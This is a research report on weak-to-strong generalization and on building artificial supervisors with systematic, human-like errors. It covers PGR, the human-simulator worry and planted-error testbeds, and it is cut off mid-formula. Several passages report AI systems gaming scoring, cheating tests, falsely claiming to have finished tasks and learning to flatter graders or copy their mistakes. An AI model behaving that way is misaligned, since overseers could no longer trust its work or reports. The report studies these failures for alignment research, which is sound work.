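# Weak supervisors built to make systematic, human-like errors

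## Why the kind of error a supervisor makes matters

Companies train language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly on human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method, people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. This works less well when people can't tell a good answer from a bad one, as when a model writes a million lines of intricate code and no reader can say with confidence whether it is safe to run. People will have to supervise systems whose work they cannot fully check, and some of their judgments will be wrong.

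Since 2023, researchers have studied this problem by training a larger model on answers from a smaller, less capable one, which takes the place of the human supervisor. But small models may make mistakes for very different reasons than people do. Some researchers therefore design the supervisor to make errors that follow a human-like pattern, then measure how much of its ability the larger model retains after training.

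### Three training runs and one number

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set out the basic experiment at OpenAI. The less capable labeller is the weak supervisor, its answers are the weak labels, and the more capable model that trains on them is the strong student. The experiment takes three training runs on the same task:

1. The researchers train a small model on correct answers. This is the weak supervisor. It then labels a fresh set of examples, getting some of them wrong.
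2. They train a large model on those weak labels, mistakes included. This is the strong student.
3. They train the same large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, the best the student could be expected to do.

The third run needs an answer key, so the design works only on tasks where the researchers know the correct answers and withhold them from the student.

The usual score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

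PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (strong ceiling − supervisor accuracy)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the ceiling is 90%, and the student reaches 75%. The student gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 1 means the bad labels didn't lower the student's score. A student that reproduced the supervisor's answer to every question would also score 60%, for a PGR of 0.

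Researchers call it weak-to-strong generalization when the student outperforms its supervisor. This can happen because a large model has already learned much of what a task requires from its general training on text, so the weak labels only have to indicate which skill the researchers want, and fairly poor labels can do that. With GPT-4 as the student and a supervisor at the level of the much older GPT-2, Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. They usually recovered only about a tenth when the task was predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is the task closest to real human feedback.

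Researchers still use the setup and the score. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes giving the problem to a team of nine AI agents at Anthropic. Two of the human authors had spent a week tuning four earlier methods on a set of chat preferences, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in 800 hours of combined work. They also gamed the scoring in ways none of the authors had predicted, and one of their better methods gave no clear gain when the researchers tried it on a production-scale model.

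PGR is based on how many questions the student gets right. It doesn't account for which mistakes the supervisor made, even though two supervisors with the same accuracy can produce very different students.

### Random and systematic error

Suppose two people each answer 1,000 arithmetic problems and get 700 right. The first is careless and makes mistakes at random. The second is careful but works every problem from left to right, so that 2 + 3 × 4 comes to 20 instead of 14, and this gives the wrong answer on 300 problems. A learner trained on the first person's answers can find no rule that fits them better than correct arithmetic, so more of these answers help it learn the correct rule. But working from left to right fits all 1,000 of the second person's answers, so training on more of them only reinforces the mistake.

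*Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026), a guide to building language-processing software, distinguishes systematic errors, which share a cause, from random errors, which have no single cause. The guide treats systematic errors as the better kind to have because one repair removes many failures at once. That is true for a developer who can find the cause, but a supervisor who holds the misconception behind the errors can't find it.

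The averaging argument has an exact form in a simple case. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) treats a student that fits a linear regression to a teacher's numbers, where the teacher is off by a fixed amount δ in its coefficients and also adds random noise of variance τ². The student's expected excess error is

δᵀΣδ + τ²d / (n − d − 1)

where d is the number of input features, n the number of labels, and Σ describes how the inputs vary. Only the second term contains n. Take ten features, a noise variance of 1 and a fixed part worth 0.05. With 111 labels the excess error is 0.15, with 1,011 it is 0.06, and no quantity of labels brings it below 0.05.

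*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) found a contrast similar to the linear regression result in language models trained with deliberately added errors. The researchers trained two models on long decimal sums, using an automatic checker that gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. With an error-free checker, the models went from about 20% correct to about 90%. Flipping some rewards at random slowed training but hardly changed the final accuracy. The researchers then made the checker also accept any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models stopped improving below their normal level. When it was "python", accuracy fell to almost nothing because the models began writing code-like text with a made-up result at the end.

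The checker's error rate did not predict how much it harmed the models. Their performance plateaued when the checker accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer. They ended up worse when it accepted near misses on only one side, even though that checker initially made strictly fewer mistakes. Systematic errors weren't always harmful. When the checker wrongly rejected every answer in English, one model switched to Chinese and kept learning arithmetic. The harm came from errors that systematically rewarded wrong answers. This setup is related to weak-to-strong training but differs from it, because the checker was perfect outside its planted flaw, and a model trained on rewards can find and exploit that flaw, whereas a student trained on fixed labels can only copy the errors in them.

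In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) give a theoretical counterpart for fixed labels. They construct two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's own error is 3 in the first and 6 in the second. The student does worse in the second case because it can represent the largest part of the supervisors' error and therefore inherits it. In the first case it can't represent that part, which drops out in training.

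The line between random and systematic error is somewhat blurred. A small model's mistakes aren't random, since they depend on the question. Burns and colleagues make this point and consider such errors much harder to handle than evenly spread noise. But if the pattern is too odd for the student to learn from the labels it sees, the mistakes may behave much like noise. In this report, a systematic error is therefore one that follows a pattern a learner can predict. Human mistakes are a worrying candidate because a model trained on human writing has seen so many of them.

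### The human simulator

The worry predates the experiments. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. Its owners add a component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, and train it on cases that people have labelled.

This could produce two different reporters. A direct translator reads the answer from the system's internal picture of the vault. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would conclude and gives that answer. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe.

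As long as every human label is correct, the simulator and the translator agree on all the training cases, so training provides no direct evidence for choosing between them. When a human mislabels a case, training rewards the simulator for predicting the mistake and penalises the translator for giving the correct answer. A slip of the finger should matter little, because a model of human belief can't predict it, but a widely shared misconception gives the simulator an advantage on every case it affects.

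This worst-case argument isn't based on results from a trained model, and Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling errors aside to work on the version of the problem with perfect labels. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) describes the same incentive in ordinary training. Neural networks tend to fit simple rules first. Fitting scattered errors takes a complicated rule, so a network may not learn them, but a very simple rule can fit some systematic errors. For example, if raters reward flattery, the rule "agree with the user" accounts for many of their ratings.

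Anthropic, in a 2025 list of open research problems, compares a model trained by a weaker supervisor to a student tested by a less intelligent teacher. The student may learn to give the answers the teacher will mark correct, even when the student can see that they are wrong.

### Why small models may give flattering results

Burns and colleagues saw that their experiment might understate this danger. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from enormous amounts of human text. The GPT-4-family students had no comparable training in predicting a GPT-2-level model, so copying their supervisor was unusually hard. A student that can't easily copy its supervisor's mistakes is more likely to learn the correct answers.

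Their measurements fit this reading. The students copied some errors, but larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller ones did, even though the training pushed all of them to agree. That is good news if it carries over to human supervisors, but the team warned that the mismatch "may inflate generalization performance today". OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the public announcement of the work, repeats the warning. The team also ran preliminary tests with artificial supervisors whose errors differed in how easy they were to imitate.

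The same reservation applies to the much higher scores reported since. In the work of Wen and colleagues, the supervisor behind the PGR of 0.97 was a language model with half a billion parameters, making whatever mistakes such a model makes. The score is real progress on that problem, but it doesn't show how the winning method would do against a supervisor whose errors the student can easily predict.

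### Errors that nobody catches

Systematic human error already matters because laboratories have begun to give AI agents research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had trained other models on its own to reduce failures such as deception and flattery, but conceded that measuring the success of such research is "enormously challenging".

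*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) argues that automating alignment research could go badly wrong even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Much of the research consists of judgments with no clear test of success, such as how far the results of an experiment on one model apply to the next. People get some of these judgments wrong in a consistent direction. Agents trained on human approval will then make errors too, and these will tend to be errors that reviewers miss, because training removes the ones they notice. The research could look sound, pass review, and support the release of a dangerous system.

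Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled. Asking more people does not always correct an error, since a panel of physicists in 1880 would have given much the same wrong answer whatever its size.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that physics did get rid of the aether and that human research is also full of errors. But they argue that science corrects itself through trial and error, whereas a mistaken safety judgment may put a dangerous system into use before anyone finds the mistake. They also expect AI errors to be harder to spot, because agents that share weights and training data may repeat one flaw across many papers, and some of their mistakes may be unlike any a human would make. This limits what human-like supervisors can reveal, since an AI system that supervises another may have blind spots that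 humans don't have.

The paper is an argument and doesn't measure how many errors get past reviewers. It does cite developers' figures from spring 2026 for detected errors. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. The paper concedes that many such errors are still fairly easy to detect, but its concern is with tasks where detection gets harder.

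### Three kinds of human-like error

Experimenters who want a more realistic weak supervisor have to decide what kinds of errors it should make. Anthropic has proposed test environments with deliberate errors for this purpose. Three kinds of error correspond most clearly to errors people make.

The first is a consistent misconception. Someone who believes that antibiotics cure colds will approve bad advice whenever colds come up but may judge other medical questions well. The error depends on the topic, so a student that can recognise the topic can predict the error.

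A supervisor can also yield to persuasion, as when a car owner agrees to a needless repair because the mechanic explains it confidently. This mistake depends on how the answer is presented, so training gives the student an incentive to become convincing. Harris and colleagues built a similar but simple setup that rewards a model for agreeing with a user's wrong sum, with an adjustable setting for how suggestible the evaluator is.

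Finally, mistakes can cluster on hard questions. A tutor might check fractions reliably, make some mistakes in algebra and guess at calculus. The tutor's average accuracy doesn't show that the labels are worst on the questions where a stronger student could add the most. One way around this is to train the student only on fractions, where the labels are good, and see whether it can still do calculus. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization.

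## How supervisors with chosen errors are built and checked

To compare a supervisor that holds a misconception with one that yields to persuasion, researchers have to choose which answers each gets wrong. They can't do this with a small model that makes its own mistakes, so they usually start from correct answers and change some of them to wrong ones. Because they know where these injected errors are, they can later check, question by question, whether the student copied them.

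### Anthropic's four-step testbed

The 2025 list of open problems that compares a model to a student with a less intelligent teacher, Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, also describes how to test the danger. It distinguishes two reward signals. R* gives credit for answers that are actually correct. R is the signal available for training, and might give credit for answers that fallible people judge to be correct. In real use nobody has R*, but researchers can choose a task where they do. For a student model M, Anthropic suggests four steps:

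1. Put systematic errors into R* on purpose. The result is R.
2. Make sure that M understands the errors in R. One way is a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's text, that explains some of them.
3. Train M on R. The researchers can add a technique that might help, such as a debate between models or training only on cases where R is very likely correct.
4. Score M on R*.

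Suppose M answers science questions and the planted error is the belief that people use only a tenth of their brains. R rewards that belief wherever it comes up and matches R* everywhere else. The researchers tell M in the system prompt that the grader holds the belief. After training, they ask M about the brain and check whether it gives the grader's answer or the correct one.

The second step is needed because Anthropic is concerned about a model that can predict the difference between R and R*, and today's models have no information about a newly invented error. If the researchers skipped this step and M still answered correctly, they couldn't tell whether the training method had kept M from copying the errors or M had never learned what they were. A simple check is to ask M, before training, to predict the grader's verdicts on new questions.

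Explaining the errors in a prompt could, though, reduce the copying that the experiment is meant to measure. Harris and colleagues discuss inoculation prompting, in which developers add text to the training prompts that justifies an unwanted behaviour. The model learns to connect the behaviour with that text, and so connects it less with ordinary use. A prompt that describes the grader's misconception might have a similar effect. Testing M with and without the prompt would help to show whether this had happened.

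Step four needs the correct answers because a list of the planted errors doesn't show how much damage they did. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies reward errors as harmful, benign or beneficial, and proves that some speed up learning. For example, scoring mediocre answers lower than they deserve can steer a model away from them and towards good ones.

Li and Cai show in a small mathematical example that more unlabelled data can't replace correct answers when checking whether a student is more accurate than its supervisor. They construct two worlds with the same questions, supervisor labels and trained students, but different correct answers. The student's average squared error is 1 higher than its supervisor's in one world and 3 lower in the other.

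### Putting the errors in

The most direct method is to edit the answer key by a rule, such as reversing the label on every question about antibiotics. Researchers then control exactly which labels are wrong, so they can repeat an experiment with the same errors or change only where the errors fall. But fixed labels don't change in response to an argument, so they can imitate a persuadable judge only if researchers work out beforehand which answers would have persuaded it. A rule also applies more uniformly than a person's beliefs. Unless someone writes in an exception, it reverses answers about antibiotics for both pneumonia and colds.

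Fine-tuning a labeller gives researchers less precise control over its errors. They train a small model on wrong answers and let it label new questions, an approach related to the simulators of student misconceptions used in education research. The model might apply the misconception to neighbouring topics or become less accurate in general, so they have to measure its errors afterwards. A labeller can also learn systematic errors from correct answers. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies teachers whose data contain accidental patterns, which can come from demographic factors or from how someone collected the data. If most photographs of one disease came from one hospital's camera, a labeller might learn to recognise the camera rather than the disease.

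A third method is to prompt a capable model to play a biased judge. This takes few resources, and the judge can read an answer and react to how it is written. But the instruction may not produce the intended bias. In *CoBRA*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2025) tested this with the framing effect, in which people tend to choose the cautious option when they read about lives saved and gamble when they read about lives lost, even if the outcomes are identical. They gave four language models the persona of a shopkeeper, the persona of an economics professor, or no persona. Earlier research suggested that the economist should be less susceptible. But the same persona behaved differently from model to model, and only GPT-4o Mini passed two simple checks on how the personas should compare. With DeepSeek-v3, the economist was more susceptible than the shopkeeper. All four models are old by the standards of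 late 2026, so newer ones may follow such instructions better.

Liu and colleagues address this problem by repeatedly measuring and adjusting the bias. A researcher sets a target, such as 2.6 on a framing scale from 0 to 4. The software runs the model through classic psychology experiments, compares its score with the target, and changes the prompt, the model's internal activations or its weights until the two match. The software covers deference to authority, following the crowd, confirmation bias and framing. They built it for simulations of social behaviour, but the same procedure could calibrate a biased supervisor.

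Capable models also tend to show more knowledge than the people they are meant to imitate. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared people with language models that were each set up to imitate one of them. The imitations tended to display perfect knowledge and picked the textbook answer more often than the people did.

Models that are weaker at mathematics may be better at imitating pupils. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models play classrooms of American pupils on 631 mathematics questions and compared the simulated success rates with real ones. Gemma-2-27b, which answered 74% of the questions correctly when not playing a pupil, reached a correlation of 0.78 for the oldest pupils. Qwen2.5-32B answered 93% correctly but reached only 0.51. Acquaye and colleagues suggest that a model can imitate someone who struggles with the questions only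 if it finds them hard too. That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3-8b imitated pupils much less accurately than Gemma-3-27b, although the two were about equally good at the mathematics (81% and 83%).

The last method, used in the arithmetic experiment by Harris and colleagues, builds the bias into the reward formula. The student sees a sum with a user's answer and has to say whether the answer is correct. If it is wrong, the student earns 1 for saying so and s for agreeing, where s represents how suggestible the evaluator is. During training s varies between 0.5 and 1.5, so flattery earns between half and one and a half times as much as honesty. When the user is right, agreeing earns at least 1 and disagreeing earns nothing.

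This setup comes close to Anthropic's four steps. The formula is R, correct arithmetic is R*, and each prompt tells the student how suggestible its evaluator is. Harris and colleagues also trained a control group on shuffled descriptions that no longer matched the rewards, to separate the effect of an accurate description from the effect of extra text in the prompt. A formula gives precise control over the size of the incentive, but the resulting supervisor has only the errors written into the formula.

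### Simulated supervisors before 2025

Several of these methods are older than the testbed. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built simulated teachers for simulated robots, which learned tasks such as walking and pressing a button. The teacher looks at two short clips of the robot and picks the better one. It is a small program with access to the true reward, and it chooses the first clip with probability

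exp(βA) / (exp(βA) + exp(βB))

where A and B are the true rewards of the two clips and β sets how rational the teacher is. At β = 0 it picks at random, and as β grows it stops making mistakes. At β = 1 it picks the better clip 73% of the time when the rewards differ by 1, and 95% of the time when they differ by 3. Its errors therefore cluster on close calls, much as a person's might.

Other versions of the teacher had other weaknesses. One reversed 10% of its choices at random. A short-sighted one gave each moment 0.9 times the weight of the next, so a moment 20 steps before the end of a clip counted only about 12% as much as the ending. Others skipped a pair when both clips were poor, or rated nearly equal clips as equal. Lee and colleagues changed one thing at a time and scored the robots on the true reward.

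The two learning algorithms that *B-Pref* tested often did badly with teachers that sometimes picked the wrong clip by chance. Teachers that skipped pairs or declared ties did much less harm, and on a hard four-legged walking task they even produced better results than perfect labels. *B-Pref* already had deliberate errors in training and a correct reward for scoring. It lacked Anthropic's second step, because the algorithms were given no information about what kind of irrationality to expect and had not been trained on text about people.

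For language models, researchers at first wanted to use real people as supervisors. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight* (2022) describes sandwiching, which uses tasks where a model is more capable than a typical person but less capable than an expert. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model, and researchers compare the results with expert-level answers. Setting up one of these experiments with human participants usually takes weeks.

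A proposal from the same year, artificial sandwiching, replaces the non-expert with a deliberately weakened language model, which shortens a trial to hours. In one suggested experiment, a small model judges a debate between two stronger ones, one of which argues for the wrong answer. In another, a model that can read only a short stretch of text questions a model that has read the whole document. The aim was to try out oversight methods quickly before testing the promising ones on people.

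The proposal itself pointed out that if the two models differ only in ability, the weaker one's best strategy is to let the stronger one do the task, which leaves nothing to oversee. Researchers might therefore have to add a conflict of goals by hand. One critic doubted that debates over multiple-choice questions were a good test, because he was interested in how an AI system finds out what a person wants. He thought the weaker model should have its own goal that the stronger one must learn.

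Another suggestion was to use chess, with a weak player taking advice from a strong program that researchers had tampered with. The program might sometimes propose a random move, or might propose moves from a second program trained to lose in ways that only a strong player would notice. This puts the errors in the adviser instead of the supervisor, but researchers still have to choose between random and systematic errors. The person who suggested it wondered whether the problem came down to learning from a noisy signal, and the discussion didn't settle whether such a problem has much to do with alignment.

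*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) used language models in place of crowdworkers who compare chatbot answers. A simple GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority of three human annotators 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another human, so by this measure GPT-4 was already a good substitute.

Models trained on human preferences improved at first and then got worse, because they were exploiting flaws in the learned reward. This over-optimisation did not appear in models trained on the GPT-4 judge's verdicts, which were too consistent. It did appear when Dubois and colleagues used a pool of 13 simulated annotators, made from different models and prompts, and reversed 25% of the pool's judgments at random.

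The noisy pool was more useful for research than the GPT-4 judge, but it produced a worse chatbot. Human judges preferred the chatbot trained on the pool's labels to a reference model 43% of the time, compared with 50% for one trained on the GPT-4 judge's labels. As a research tool, *AlpacaFarm* ranked 11 systems in almost the same order as a human-based evaluation did, with a rank correlation of 0.98. It is a precursor to work on systematic error rather than an example of it, because the added errors were random and the simulated annotators were based on models much more powerful than the ones they trained.

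### Four supervisors with the same accuracy

Suppose that, of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, 250 are about medicine, 250 have a persuasive argument for the wrong answer, and 250 are the hardest. Assume that these properties are unrelated, so that, for example, about a quarter of the medical questions are also among the hardest. Four supervisors each label 250 questions wrongly. One makes its errors at random, and each of the others makes all of its errors in a different one of the three groups. The table gives the approximate share of wrong labels.

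| Where the errors are | All questions | Medicine | Persuasive wrong answer | Hardest quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anywhere, at random | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Medicine | 25% | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| Persuasive wrong answer | 25% | 25% | 100% | 25% |
| Hardest quarter | 25% | 25% | 25% | 100% |

All four supervisors are 75% accurate. They differ only on the diagonal, so an audit will miss a pattern if it sorts the questions the wrong way. Someone who divided the medical supervisor's labels into easy and hard questions would find a 25% error rate in both groups and might conclude that the mistakes were random.

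An error rate of 100% keeps the example simple but isn't very realistic. A supervisor that guesses on hard yes-or-no questions will get about half of them right, so it would have to guess on the hardest 500 to make about 250 errors.

The supervisors must have the same overall accuracy, or comparing them shows little about error structure. If the persuadable supervisor got only 60% right, its student would train on 150 more wrong labels than the others, and that alone could explain a worse result. Unequal accuracy also distorts PGR. With a ceiling of 95%, two extra points of student accuracy add 0.1 to PGR if the supervisor is at 75%, but 0.2 if it is at 85%.

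The match has to hold on the test questions too, because PGR uses the supervisor's test accuracy. Researchers should also check the balance of answers, because if one supervisor's errors all turn "no" into "yes", its student may learn to say yes more often, whatever the topic.

Supervisors matched on accuracy can still differ in how similar they are to the student. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) paired four weak models with three strong ones on 15 language tasks and measured how similar each pair was before training, to see whether similarity predicted the student's gain. Li and Cai cite this work as evidence that the gain depends on how well supervisor and student complement each other, not only on accuracy. This matters when comparing a rule with a prompted model from the student's own family. The prompted model may make the same mistakes as the student,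 which would then be less likely to correct the model's wrong labels.

### Checking whether the errors are human-like

A supervisor can have a planned pattern of errors without resembling a person. One check is to give people the same questions and see whether they fail on the same ones. Raw agreement is misleading here, since two people who each get 95% right will agree on most questions even if their mistakes have nothing in common. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a statistic called Cohen's kappa, or κ. For two labellers with accuracies p₁ and p₂, the agreement expected by chance is

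c = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

where agreement means that both are right or both are wrong. Then

κ = (observed agreement − c) / (1 − c)

Suppose a person and an artificial supervisor both answer 750 of the 1,000 questions correctly. By chance, they would agree on 62.5% of the questions and share about 63 errors. If they actually share 150 errors, they agree on 80% of the questions and κ is 0.47. A κ of 0 means their errors overlap no more than chance, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same questions.

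Geirhos and colleagues applied this to image recognition. Neural networks' errors were highly consistent with one another, but in two experiments, with line drawings and with images whose shape and texture conflicted, their consistency with people's errors was close to zero. Later systems come closer to people. In *HumanVQA* (2026), which uses questions about images, the best models reached a κ of about 0.4 with the human consensus. When people could take their time, each person's κ with the rest was 0.63 or 0.51, depending on the condition. One *HumanVQA* baseline simulates responders with a model's exact accuracy but places their errors at random, like those of the first supervisor in the table.

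People don't all make the same mistakes, so a κ of 1 would be the wrong target. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how people and vision models group visual elements, found an average κ of 0.489 between pairs of people, with pairs ranging from 0.150 to 0.812. These results all come from vision, so they show how to do the check, but not how human-like a language model's labels are.

Kappa also doesn't measure which wrong answer a labeller picks. Acquaye and colleagues' simulated pupils struggled with roughly the same questions as real pupils, but the two groups' most popular wrong answers matched on only 31–47% of the questions. The paper calls this modestly above chance, which it puts at 20–25%. That seems generous, because a random pick among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would match a third of the time. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) found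 a moderate correlation between the probabilities that models give to wrong answers and the share of students who choose them. Small models did about as well as large ones, which is mildly encouraging for using a small model as the supervisor.

Another check is to reword the questions. Errors caused by a misconception should persist after rewording more often than errors caused by inattention, though people aren't perfectly consistent either. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) changed single words in everyday reasoning problems and found that this could raise or lower the accuracy of both people and language models. It also tested a second group of 70 people to find out whether the errors were consistent or came from guessing. A supervisor that reverses every label on a topic passes any consistency test, which makes it less human in that respect than one that sometimes gets the reworded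 question right.

Researchers can test a persuadable supervisor by showing it the same answer with and without a confident argument and measuring how its verdict changes, using both wrong and correct answers. Data on human confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, can indicate how large the change should be. The change should also depend on the circumstances, as it does in people. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) reports that models told to act like humans could reproduce human biases accurately. In most cases, though, they didn't reproduce the effect, or lack of effect, that a more demanding conversation beforehand had on those biases in people.

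The *AlpacaFarm* results suggest a further test: training one student on the artificial labels and another on human labels, then comparing what goes wrong. GPT-4's judgments looked close enough to human ones, and the differences became clear only when a model was trained on them. This comparison is probably the most relevant check for weak supervision, but it needs human labels, and much of the reason for building an artificial supervisor was to avoid collecting them.

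### Easier or harder to copy than human error

No injected error will match human error exactly, and the mismatch can bias the results in either direction.

A planted error rule may be too easy for a student to copy. "Wrong on every medical question" is a simple rule, while real medical misconceptions vary from person to person and with the wording of the question. Some people think antibiotics cure colds and others don't, and the same person may answer differently when the question mentions a virus. A student needs many more examples to learn these patterns from labels alone, so an experiment with a simple rule could exaggerate how much a student would copy people's errors.

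On the other hand, the student's training text already contains many human misconceptions, but it may not contain the planted rule. A few labels might be enough for the student to recognise a familiar kind of human grader and predict that grader's other errors. In that case the experiment would understate the danger, as Burns and colleagues feared theirs did.

Which effect is larger probably depends on the error. A popular misconception is simple and familiar, so it should be easy for a student to copy. A rule such as "wrong whenever the question has an odd number of words" is also simple, but it is unlike anything people believe. Anthropic's second step helps with unfamiliar rules by giving the student an exact description of the grader in its prompt, which no model will have of a real person. But a paragraph is a crude substitute for years of human writing, because it has none of the surrounding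 detail.

Researchers could measure this mismatch before training by asking the student to predict the artificial supervisor's mistakes on one set of questions and real people's mistakes on another, with a chance baseline for each. If the student predicts the planted errors far better than the human ones, the experiment may be a harder test than real supervision. If it predicts the human errors better, a good PGR is weaker evidence that the student would do well under real supervision. Labels from people working under a time limit would remove the need to imitate human errors, but they cost more and give researchers less control over where the errors fall.

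## Equal accuracy, different errors: what the student recovers

The most direct evidence on error structure comes from an appendix to a 2023 paper by Burns and colleagues. They held the supervisor's accuracy fixed, changed how easily the student could predict its mistakes, and measured what the student learned. They presented the three experiments as a first look. All three used GPT-4-family base models, which OpenAI had trained to predict text but not yet to act as chatbots.

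### When the student can copy every answer

The first experiment used SciQ, a set of fairly simple science questions. Burns and colleagues ran each item through a mid-sized model, which turned it into a long list of numbers called features. They left the model unchanged and trained only a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each feature by a weight and sums the results to decide whether an answer is correct.

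The supervisor's probe could use only the first k features, while the student's could use more. The student could therefore reproduce anything the supervisor computed by setting the extra weights to zero. The supervisor trained on 10,000 items with correct answers and then labelled another 13,000 for the student.

The student barely improved on its supervisor. On test questions it agreed with the supervisor far more often than the supervisor was right, so it had learned many of its mistakes. Agreement stayed below 100%, probably because the student had limited data and training slightly penalised large weights.

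For comparison, the team flipped some of the correct labels at random until the full set was only as accurate as the supervisor's. A student trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels were.

Another experiment combined systematic and random errors. It started with a supervisor that used 300 features, whose answers the student could copy exactly, and flipped varying numbers of its labels at random. The student returned to roughly the accuracy the supervisor had before the flips, filtering out the noise but keeping the supervisor's own mistakes.

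A student can score a respectable PGR without correcting any of its supervisor's systematic errors. Suppose a supervisor is 80% accurate and someone flips a fifth of its labels at random. The labels are now 68% accurate (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If the strong ceiling is 90%, a student that reaches 80% has a PGR of 12/22, or 0.55, even if it has copied all the supervisor's original mistakes. People make careless slips and also share misconceptions, so a respectable PGR on human labels could come entirely from removing the slips.

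Li and Cai's theory gives a reason for the first result. For a student that fits a linear model under squared error with unlimited data, their formula comes to

improvement over the supervisor = U − A

where U is the part of the supervisor's error that the student can't represent, and A is the error the student would have after training on correct labels. In the probe experiment the student can represent the supervisor's answers completely. The only part of the supervisor's error out of its reach is then the part of the truth that is out of its reach, so U equals A and the improvement is zero. The experiment used a classifier and limited data, so the formula fits it only loosely.

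*Trust Functions* (2026) similarly summarises other recent theory, in which students inherit a teacher's systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data allows students to correct them.

### Six sets of labels with one error rate

In the second experiment, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned whole models on ordinary language tasks. For each task they prepared six sets of weak labels with the same error rate. One set came from a small model in the usual way. For the other five they started from the correct answers and flipped the labels of:

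- random items
- the longest prompts, counted in characters
- the shortest prompts
- the items on which the strong ceiling model was least confident
- the items that the strong ceiling model got right with the most confidence

If the small model is 70% accurate, the labels in the "longest prompts" set are wrong on the longest 30% of prompts and right on the rest. A single rule about length describes all of these errors, unlike the random flips, which follow no rule.

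The student's PGR varied widely across the six sets, even though supervisor accuracy was the same in all of them. The paper shows the scores only as plots, but it reports that students recovered more of the gap when the errors were harder for them to imitate. Random flips gave good results.

The two sets based on the ceiling model's confidence are closer to human error than they may look. Items that the ceiling model confidently gets right are the worst to mislabel, because each wrong label contradicts something the student could have known. Human labels are wrong in roughly this way when people hold a popular misconception that a capable model can recognize as false. Mislabelling the items that the ceiling model is least sure of should do less damage, since the student would have missed many of them anyway.

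Length is a cruder substitute. People may well make more mistakes on long texts, but they don't get every long text wrong and every short one right. Random flips are the least realistic. Burns and colleagues warn that it is trivial to pick errors that give good results, and that such errors are very unlike the human errors researchers ultimately want to study.

### Accuracy that rises and then falls

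The team also tracked how often student and supervisor agreed during training. With labels from a small model, the student often learned the task first and then the small model's mistakes. When the errors fell on the longest prompts, the student started copying them much sooner. With random flips, it often kept improving throughout training, because it learned from the correct labels without learning to predict the flips.

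The paper's main text reports the same rise and fall in accuracy. When predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students much larger than their supervisor often improved at first, then started getting worse well before the end of the first epoch (one pass through the training data). When student and supervisor were close in size, accuracy usually kept rising.

Models normally overfit by memorising repeated examples, but this student overfitted while seeing each example for the first time, so it must have been learning a general pattern in the supervisor's mistakes. More data of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem because, as Burns and colleagues point out, plain training on unlimited weak labels should lead to perfect imitation of the supervisor and a PGR of zero.

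To measure how much this hurt performance, they checked the student against the correct answers during training and kept its best version. On chatbot preferences, this raised PGR by about 5 percentage points. On the language tasks, it raised PGR by 15 points over the final model and by 10 points over stopping when agreement with held-out weak labels was highest. Researchers without the correct answers can use held-out weak labels to choose when to stop, but these are a poor guide because a student that copies the supervisor's mistakes scores better on labels with the same kind of mistake.

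Later work supports this pattern, though mostly through theory or studies of the errors that models make naturally. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analyse a simple image network that learns from an even simpler one. When data are plentiful, the student corrects its teacher's labels early in training, but they observe that further training can make the student worse. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error and also concludes that a strong model should not be trained too much on weak labels.

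*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) found significant overfitting in three series of language models on two mathematical benchmarks. According to the paper, discarding incorrect labels can lower the quality of the remaining questions, which leaves the student weak on hard ones.

### The confidence loss

If the student starts out right and then learns the supervisor's mistakes, one remedy is to make it hold on to what it already believes. Burns and colleagues did this with the confidence loss, an added training term that rewards the student for keeping its own confident predictions. On a yes-or-no task, training minimises

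L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

The terms are:

- f(x) is the student's probability that the answer to item x is yes, and f_w(x) is the supervisor's.
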